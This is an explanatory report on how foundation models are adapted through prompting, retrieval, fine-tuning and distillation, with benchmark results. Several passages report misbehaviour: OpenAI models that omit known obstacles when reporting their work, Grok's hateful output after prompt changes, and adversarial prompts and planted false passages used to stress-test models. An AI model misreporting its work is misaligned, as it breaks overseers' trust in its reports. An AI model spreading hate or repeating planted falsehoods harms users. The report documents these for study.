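# How foundation models are adapted: prompting, retrieval, fine-tuning and distillation, and who answers for the result

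## What does adapting a foundation model involve?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. EU law calls this a general-purpose AI model. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Few companies can afford that, so a law firm that wants help with contracts, or a shop that wants a chatbot, normally adapts a model that someone else has built. The business can write instructions for the model (prompting), connect it to documents (retrieval), train it further (fine-tuning), or use its outputs to train a different model (distillation).

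### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. The model's context is the text it receives when it runs, which consists of the instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. From the context, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens j, where sᵢ is the score of token i.

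*Transformers*, a set of lecture slides (Wollowski, 2024), uses the example "Thanks for all the". The model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, including "fish". Software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred repetitions of this process.

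What makes "fish" likely or unlikely is the model's weights. A language model is a network of simple computing units in layers, and a weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. There are billions of them. If θ stands for all the weights together, the whole computation is

P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁; θ)

or in words, the probability of the next token given all the earlier tokens and the weights. The context changes with every request, while the weights stay the same for everyone who uses the model. In between, the model computes a large set of temporary numbers called activations, which depend on both. Anyone who wants different output from the model has to change the context, the weights or the activations, or else use another model.

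### What training has done before a company gets the model

Most developers publish little about how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of training for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, scientific papers and other sources. At each step, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true token slightly more probable. Next came a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and factual questions, and then a stage on long documents, which let the model handle a context of about 65,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not yet been trained specifically to be an assistant.

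Post-training for Olmo 3 has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests with good answers. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and shifts probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, for instance those that a program can check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million supervised examples and about 260,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter version that answers directly. A sister model from the same base writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so post-training alone can turn one base model into two quite different products.

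Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens and its pretraining data at 5.93 trillion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 130. The gap in training time is smaller. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took nine of those days, partly because the team ran each step several times with different settings. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 56 days at $2.75 million, far less than the leading commercial models cost.

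A model's developer has normally fine-tuned it before a company receives it. A company that fine-tunes it again uses the same kind of procedure on much less data. Often the company receives a system that includes more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Some adaptations change the model, and others change only the system around it.

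### The four methods

Prompting changes the model's context. A company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, and may add a few worked examples for the model to imitate. *Foundation model customization*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, recommends trying this first. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adaptation methods, notes that prompting works even on models that customers can reach only over the internet, such as GPT-6. However, a long prompt adds computation to every request, although providers can store part of that work, and results can vary a good deal with the wording and the order of the examples.

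Retrieval also works through the context, but the text comes from a store of documents outside the model. When a user asks a question, search software finds relevant passages in the store and places them in the context next to the question. The model then answers with its weights unchanged. If a company replaces last year's price list in the store with this year's, the next answer can draw on the new prices without further training.

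Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The company collects examples of what it wants, typically far fewer than the original developer used, and continues training on them. It can update all the weights, update only some, or freeze them and train a small addition. LoRA takes the last approach, and in *Specialization*, a university lecture, Sala (2026) calls it perhaps the most popular variant of this kind. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite work by Davidson and colleagues that found fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

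In distillation, a company trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The training step is often ordinary fine-tuning, but the examples come from the teacher, whose weights don't change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. It also points out that distillation can spread advanced abilities even when the teacher's developer keeps its weights private.

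| Method | What it alters | Access it needs | Does the change persist? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The context | Ordinary API | Only while the company keeps sending the text | Delete or rewrite the text |
| Retrieval | An outside document store, and through it the context | Ordinary API, plus the company's own search software | The store persists; each passage lasts only as long as it stays in the context | Correct or remove documents, or disconnect the store |
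| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a trained addition to them | Fine-tuning API or downloaded weights | Yes, in every request to the tuned model | Go back to a saved copy of the original, or detach the addition |
| Distillation | The weights of a different model, the student | Ordinary API to collect the teacher's outputs; fine-tuning API or downloaded weights for the student | Yes, in the student, even if the teacher disappears | Withdraw the student or restore its earlier weights |

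### Who controls access, and who does the adapting

An API is an interface that lets one company's software send requests to a model running on another company's computers. With ordinary access, a customer sends a context and gets text back. A fine-tuning API also accepts training examples, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The customer gets only the kinds of training the provider offers, which is why *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) calls such models "gray-box". Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have that limit. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), a description of the architecture,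 and code that can output the full probability distribution for any input. Such a model need not be open source, since its developer may withhold the training data and code or attach conditions to the licence.

How long an adaptation lasts also depends on how the model is accessed. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in steps. On May 7, 2026, it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep working only until OpenAI retires the base model, so a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 leaves the standard API on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4.1 itself. By contrast, a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, or make anyone install a corrected version.

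Adapting and using a foundation model involves four roles. The original developer trains the model, a second company adapts it, a third deploys it in a product or in its own work, and the end user types the questions or reads the answers. For example, a developer might release a model, a software firm might fine-tune it on medical notes, and a hospital might offer it to patients. The hospital will probably write its own system prompt, which also adapts the model. One company can fill several roles, and OpenAI fills most of them when it trains a model and sells it to the public as ChatGPT. Several companies can also share a role, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes chains in which they adapt and deploy a model one after another. It also adds the recipient, who is affected by what the system does but had no part in producing it. An example is a loan applicant whom a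 bank turns down because of a model's output. The EU AI Act defines its own legal roles, such as provider and deployer, which do not exactly match these everyday ones.

There are many companies in the middle of the chain. Williams and colleagues reported in early 2025 that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

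### Depth of intervention and behavioural change

The four methods are commonly ordered by what they involve: prompting changes the context, retrieval adds an outside document store, fine-tuning changes the weights, and distillation trains a different model. Several less common techniques fit on this scale too. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) defines a soft prompt as a set of trainable vectors placed before the input while the model stays frozen. It acts much like a written prompt, but it is learned through training and is not readable text. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model runs. To build a vector that makes refusals more likely, researchers can compare the activations on harmful requests that the model refuses with those on harmless requests that it answers. Model editing changes selected weights, for example to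 replace a single fact. Weight merging combines fine-tuned copies of one model without further training. If θ₀ is the original weights and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two tuned copies, the merged model is θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀) + b(θ₂ − θ₀), where a and b set how much of each copy to add. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly rounds almost all of them. Most of these techniques require access to the weights, and researchers disagree about where each belongs on the scale. Park and colleagues group soft prompts with steering, whereas *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups them with LoRA as a form of fine-tuning.

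This ordering ranks the methods by depth of intervention, meaning where someone makes a change. Behavioural change is a separate quantity that measures how far the adapted model's outputs differ from the original's on the same requests. It covers both the intended task and everything else. A company that fine-tunes a model to write insurance letters wants the letters to change a lot and the model's answers to medical questions to stay the same.

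AWS advises customers to fine-tune if prompting "alone is not enough", which suggests that fine-tuning does more. Ostermann and colleagues make a stronger claim. They compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and prompting to choosing a different starting point in it, and they recommend changing the weights when the desired change is global and lasting. This is plausible because new weights affect every request, while a prompt affects only the requests it accompanies. But their ratings come from a qualitative reading of earlier studies, and they call them "indicative rather than definitive".

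The formula gives no reason to expect the two orderings to agree. The probability of the next token depends on both the context and the weights, and a change to either can shift it a lot. A system prompt that tells a model to answer only in French changes no weights but alters nearly every reply, whereas quantisation changes nearly all the weights and is intended to have little noticeable effect. There is also some broader evidence that shallow changes can matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues, whose results Williams and colleagues summarise, studied improvements made after training, including better prompts, added software and fine-tuning. Most of these raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done. However, the finding covers only ability on chosen tests, not the rest of the model's behaviour.

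So the familiar ordering ranks methods by how deeply they intervene in the model. Whether it also ranks them by how much they change the model's behaviour is an open question, and answering it requires measuring each method's effects both on its intended task and on other tasks.

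## What can a prompt change?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only have an effect through the activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a small neural network called an MLP. In the attention layer, the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares. The layer outputs an average of vectors computed from the tokens, weighted by these shares. The MLP transforms that average and passes the result to the next block.

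If a system prompt contains the words "Answer in French", then at every later position the model can use vectors computed from those words, and by the last block the scores favour French tokens. This works because the training data included many instructions and patterns followed by text that conformed to them. Worked examples act the same way. If a prompt shows three customer complaints, each followed by a category, and then a fourth complaint, the model will usually add a category. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model stores nothing.

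### Instructions and their priority

Providers generally train their models to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. Otherwise any customer could tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. But this training creates only a tendency. The model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as tokens in one context, separated by markers, and it can still follow a later message over an earlier instruction.

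In 2025 a few lines of instructions twice changed the public behaviour of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In the first incident, xAI said, someone altered Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI described the new text only as directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player earned. This went on for "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

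xAI explained the July incident in more detail, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update added a set of outdated instructions to the text Grok received, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff ran ablations, meaning that they removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and they blamed three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging,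 and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Grok had received conflicting instructions, and in those threads the ones about tone won.

NDTV quotes xAI as saying that the root cause of Grok's toxic replies was "independent of the underlying language model". That fairly describes what xAI had changed, but the model still had to be capable of such replies. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made this point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that language models first train on unfiltered online data, and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

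Outsiders can't fully check xAI's diagnosis either. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about political correctness is missing from the history of Grok's published prompts. xAI had also changed the published prompt at around the same time, and Fortune (2025) reported new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views if they are substantiated. So the 16-hour episode is good evidence that instructions alone can cause extreme behaviour, but weaker evidence about which lines were responsible.

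xAI's changes to Grok's prompts shifted some of its political answers, but perhaps not all the ones xAI wanted to shift. The New York Times put political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompts, and The Decoder summarises the results. By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

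Companies also use instructions to correct a model's behaviour. Later in July, xAI found that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked what it thought, it searched for Musk's opinions. xAI mitigated both problems by changing the prompt, as Willison recorded. OpenAI has since used instructions to reduce a less conspicuous fault. In tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). For instance, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that uses the same models outside Codex would have to supply such instructions itself.

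### Examples in the prompt

A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, usually a handful, and a many-shot prompt adds hundreds or more, which long contexts now allow. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared these approaches on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The test used six sets of 200 questions on topics such as arithmetic, logical fallacies and social situations.

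With instructions alone, the model averaged 74.5% accuracy. With 100 examples in the prompt, it reached 76.9%, with 200 it reached 77.8%, and with 300 it fell back to 76.9%. The effect varied more between individual tasks. On elementary mathematics, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.5% with 100 examples, whereas on yes-or-no reading questions it slipped from 90% to 88.5%. The highest average, 78.3%, came from a setup that picked the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 and put only those in the prompt. Five relevant examples therefore did about as well as hundreds of fixed ones and cost much less per request.

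Krazius and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the leading methods, but they compared only the best and second-best configurations on each task. We therefore can't tell from their tests whether adding examples is better than adding none, though on mathematics the gap looks substantial.

### Automatic prompt optimisation

A company can have software propose changes to a prompt and keep the ones that raise a score, instead of rewriting the prompt by hand. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model that reviews its own failures. The method needs a starting prompt, a set of training tasks, a way to score answers, and a limit on the number of runs, where a run is one attempt at a task plus its scoring. The system it improves may contain several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for writing the final answer.

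1. GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. It picks a candidate to improve. It first finds which candidates have the top score on each selection task, and drops any that another candidate matches or beats across the board. It then draws one at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks.
3. It runs this candidate on a few feedback tasks and records the model's reasoning, its answers and any comments from the scoring software, such as an error message from a compiler.
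4. A language model receives the current prompt along with these records, works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. GEPA tries the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score improves, the prompt joins the pool of candidates and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the runs are used up. GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

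In one experiment, the system had to answer questions that draw on several documents. One of its prompts asked the model to write a second search query after seeing a summary of the first document. The original prompt was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's final version fills most of a page. It explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed, and gives an example: if the first document has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GEPA derived these instructions from failed runs, though a person could also have written them.

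When Agrawal and colleagues dropped the random draw in step 2 and always improved the current best prompt, the search tended to get stuck, and the average gain over four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

The GEPA paper compared its method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each task and adjusts the weights towards those that score above the group's average. GRPO trained a LoRA addition to Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and used 24,000 runs per task. GEPA used the same model with its weights frozen.

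| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
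| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA, which optimizes the prompt, outperformed training the weights on five of the six tasks and used far fewer runs. The largest gains came on the two document tasks, where the model plausibly had the ability but lacked a good description of the job. Training the weights did better on competition mathematics.

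This is one comparison on a small model, and it favoured GEPA in two ways. GRPO received only a number for each run, while GEPA also received written feedback, so part of GEPA's advantage may come from that feedback rather than from working on the prompt. GRPO also barely improved on the starting prompt for HotpotQA and did slightly worse than it on IFBench, which suggests a better training setup might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues did try updating all the weights instead of a LoRA addition, and the results were similar.

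Other optimisers do less well. Krazius and colleagues built a simpler one that made at most three rounds of revisions. Its prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, slightly below the handwritten instructions. Their tasks were short questions with fixed answers, so there was probably less for a better instruction to explain.

### Context as a temporary weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding text to the context has exactly the same effect on the output as a particular change to the weights. Consider one block of a transformer, and let W be the first weight matrix of its MLP. Let a be the attention layer's output for some token without the prompt, and a′ the output for the same token with the prompt. With the prompt, the MLP starts by computing Wa′. It would get the same result without the prompt if W changed by

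ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖ is its length. To check this, multiply ΔW by a. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the result is W(a′ − a), and adding Wa gives Wa′. For example, if a = (1, 0), a′ = (1, 2) and W is the identity matrix, then ΔW is all zeros except for a 2 in the lower left corner.

The theorem requires only that an MLP follow a layer that can take in context, and that a not be zero. The theorem's change to W is the smallest that would make Wa equal to Wa′, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It also has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row, which makes it the simplest case of the low-rank changes that LoRA trains. Real transformers have many blocks and "skip connections", which add a layer's input to its output. For these, Dherin and colleagues prove a longer version that also changes a vector in each block. They checked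 it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

ΔW is a mathematical equivalent of what the model does, but the model never computes it. It exists for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model, so the theorem can't explain why a prompt helps with a task. Dherin and colleagues rely on narrower results for that. In a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, they show that reading examples is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the procedure that fine-tuning uses. In experiments on linear regression, the implied updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. It is unclear whether this carries over to large models answering ordinary questions.

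The formula also shows how a prompt differs from fine-tuning. Both a and a′ depend on the token the model is processing, so the same prompt corresponds to a different ΔW at each position, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to all tokens. Dherin and colleagues approximated a prompt's effect with one fixed weight change, fitted to up to 100 sample inputs, but only in a single-block transformer. Companies can also train a prompt's effect into a model's weights through distillation.

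### What prompting cannot elicit

A weight change can reproduce the effect of any prompt, but the reverse does not always hold. *When do prompting and prefix-tuning work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines what a prompt can do inside an attention layer whose weights are frozen. It includes trained prefixes, a kind of soft prompt that can add vectors at every layer and is more powerful than a written prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, ranks written prompts lowest in expressive power because they must consist of tokens from the vocabulary.

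Suppose that without a prefix, a token gives 60% of its attention to one word, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. The proportions between the three words stay the same, because the softmax formula computes each word's score separately and the prefix only adds to the total that the formula divides by. If o is the layer's output without the prefix, p is the vector that the prefix contributes and α is the prefix's share of attention, the new output is

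(1 − α)o + αp

A prefix of a single vector can pull an attention layer's output towards a fixed point, which is the same whatever the user writes. It can't change how the layer compares the user's words with each other. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

This proof holds exactly for one attention layer. In later layers, the prefix has already altered the vectors that represent the user's words, so attention between them can shift. Petrov and colleagues cautiously conclude that prompting can bring out skills a model already has but may fail on new tasks that require new patterns of attention. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) reaches a related result by constructing a small dataset that a one-layer transformer can't memorise with a trained prompt of any length, because two examples share a token and need different outputs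 for it.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a model is trained to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a prompt shows it mostly heads, it will predict heads. If a user has only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, the ideal predictor would start with just those two possibilities and quickly settle on one. But after any sequence of flips, the model's probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads has a single peak, so no prompt made of flips can produce this predictor. In experiments, trained prefixes improved the predictions but did not overcome this limit. Methods that change the weights were more flexible.

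These results apply to particular models, and the opposite result holds for others. In a later paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, Petrov and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. How much a prompt can change therefore depends on what the model learned in training. A large commercial model has learned a great deal, wanted and unwanted, so a business writing a prompt for a common task is unlikely to run into these theoretical limits first.

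### Where prompts are fragile

Harmless-looking additions to a prompt can sharply lower a model's score. Agrawal and colleagues searched for such additions by running GEPA, their prompt-search algorithm, in reverse. One prompt they found for GPT-5 Mini includes the length of the Nile and the facts that honey never spoils and dolphins sleep with one eye open. It still contains the full task and the correct answer format. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five attempts at each, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of a number. The model may still have solved many of the problems, but software that reads only the last line of each response would have received no usable answer from most of them. Accidental changes will rarely do so much damage, because an algorithm searched for this wording. But nobody reading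 the prompt would have predicted the result, so even small edits are worth testing.

Long conversations can weaken a prompt too. In the formula above, α is the prompt's share of attention. Each new message adds terms to the softmax denominator, so α shrinks unless the model scores the system prompt more highly as the conversation grows. Training can teach it to do so, and a company can repeat important instructions later in the context. The model also continues from the earlier messages, which was the danger in telling Grok to match the tone of a thread. We can't calculate from the formula how fast a given model drifts, so a company has to test its prompt in conversations as long as its customers' own.

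A prompt can also stop working as intended when the provider replaces the model. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The transferred prompts raised the average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They did better than the GPT-4.1 Mini prompts on claim checking, but on LiveBench-Math they added only 1.1 points instead of 5.9. Moving to a stronger model can also call for shorter prompts. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their standing instructions and task prompts to avoid "bloated context".

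## What does retrieval change, and what does it leave alone?

Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds text to the model's context, as a system prompt does, but the text changes with every question.

### From documents to an answer

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions from its policy documents. Software first splits the documents into chunks, since a whole policy would fill much of the context with irrelevant text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who coined the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. If a split separates "We cover burst pipes" from "unless the house has been empty for 30 days", the chatbot may find only the first half and promise a payment that the policy excludes. Some systems reduce this risk by letting neighbouring chunks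 overlap.

A neural network called an embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The vectors go into an index, which lets software find the ones nearest to a query's vector without comparing it with all of them. The search is usually approximate, so it occasionally misses a close match.

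When a customer asks "Will you pay if my boiler floods the kitchen?", the system turns the question into a vector too. It scores a chunk by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A chunk about "escape of water" can score highly even though it shares no important words with the question. Keyword search scores chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, which suits names and policy numbers. Lewis and colleagues' system answered 44.0% of one set of general questions correctly with vector search and 31.8% with keyword search. Keyword search did slightly better on a task that involved fact-checking claims full of names. Many systems run both and combine the results.

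The search may return far more text than the model needs, so a second model can rerank the candidates and keep the best. In *Predict the Retrieval! Test Time Adaptation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small reranking model to cut up to 50 web pages per question down to 20 sentences. Software then puts the remaining passages into the model's context with the question and an instruction, such as to use only these documents. The model generates an answer and can cite the passages by number. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) add a small model that drops chunks that have little to do with the question before the main model answers. After it answers, software removes citations that don't support the claims attached to them.

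### How much each passage counts

Lewis and colleagues wrote the process as a formula, in which x is the question, y an answer and z a retrieved passage:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Here p(z|x) is the share that the search component assigns to passage z, and the shares add up to 1. p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model produces answer y after reading only question x and passage z. Suppose the search returns two passages with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives a particular answer with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second. The overall probability of that answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A passage with a small share can't change this total much, whatever it contains.

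A variant of the formula does this sum separately for every token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had the most weight at the start of the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another at the start of *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, the weights evened out. The model apparently needed a passage to choose the book but could complete the title from what it learned in training.

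Lewis and colleagues trained the language model and part of the search component together, so their version of RAG included fine-tuning. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the pipeline most current systems use, which leaves the language model unchanged and places all the passages in one context. The model then computes p(y|x, z₁, …, zₖ), which lets it combine facts from different passages. The search scores now determine only which passages are included, and perhaps their order. The model's attention layers determine how much each passage counts, so a false passage that scored just high enough to be included could dominate the answer.

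A few research systems combine retrieval with fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues briefly train the model to predict the second part of each retrieved passage from the first, have it answer the question, and then reset the weights. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 55.6% to 75.0% on one set of medical questions, but only from 29.8% to 31.9% on a broader set. The method also took about 2.5 seconds per question instead of 0.4.

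### Searching more than once

A single lookup fails if the customer words the question badly, or if the right search depends on the results of an earlier one. *ITER* (2026) traces the alternative to systems such as WebGPT and ReAct, which made search an action the model can take while working on a problem. This still happens in the context. The model writes a search request, software runs it and adds the results there, and the model then writes either another request or an answer. In these agentic systems, as *SoK* (2026) describes them, the model determines when to search, what to search for and whether the results are good enough.

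Letting an agent run the search can greatly improve retrieval. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a test of search for company knowledge bases, a single search ranked the right document first 8.41% of the time, compared with 49.59% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the single search was a weak baseline because the underlying search tool favoured speed over quality. The gains were more modest in *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), where the agent needed more than one round of searching to find the right document on 18 of 120 questions. In one case, it kept retrieving an uninformative passage until it put the date back into its query, and it found the right passage on the fourth search. In another, its searches drifted towards plausible but wrong evidence, and its answer scored 2.00, compared with 4.75 for a single lookup.

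A long search is also a sign that the attempt may fail. *Search-P1* (2026) found that failed attempts involved three or more rounds of searching more often than successful ones, probably because harder questions lead to more searching.

### When a document contradicts the model

A retrieved passage may conflict with what the model learned in training. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested such conflicts with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, an AI model wrote a false passage, styled as a news report, that supported a wrong answer. The standard prompt warned the model being tested that the passage might be incorrect, and told it to give the answer it believed if the passage conflicted with that answer. A second prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then either answer from it or decline.

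The table gives the percentage of answers that repeated the planted falsehood. "Earlier" events happened before the models' training data ended, and "later" events happened afterwards.

| Model | Earlier, standard prompt | Earlier, checking prompt | Later, standard prompt | Later, checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
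| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |

Without any passage, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 78% of the questions about earlier events. For later events, none of the models Lai and Huang tested got more than 10% right, so almost nothing in their training could contradict a false report. This is a problem for retrieval, because companies mostly use it to supply new or private facts that aren't in the model's training data.

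The checking prompt made every model worse on earlier events. It asked the model to check the passage but also to treat it as the main source, and a fluent false passage looks relevant and consistent. The prompt also did harm when the passages were true. GPT-5.1's accuracy on earlier events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because it declined to answer. A better prompt warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost to misleading passages under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages hardly changed. But the better prompt can't do much when the model has no knowledge to fall back on. On a set of later events, o4-mini still repeated 75.2% of the falsehoods.

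Instructions had an even larger effect in a test with newer models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before a question, usually about a film, book or other creative work. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge instead of the document, the rates were 6.1% and 7.6% on a sample of 100 questions. The higher rates probably overstate how easily false text misleads the models, since a model could reasonably treat a bare statement before a question as a premise. When GPT-5.5 had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched to the false one for 94.6% of obscure facts and 71.0% of well-known ones.

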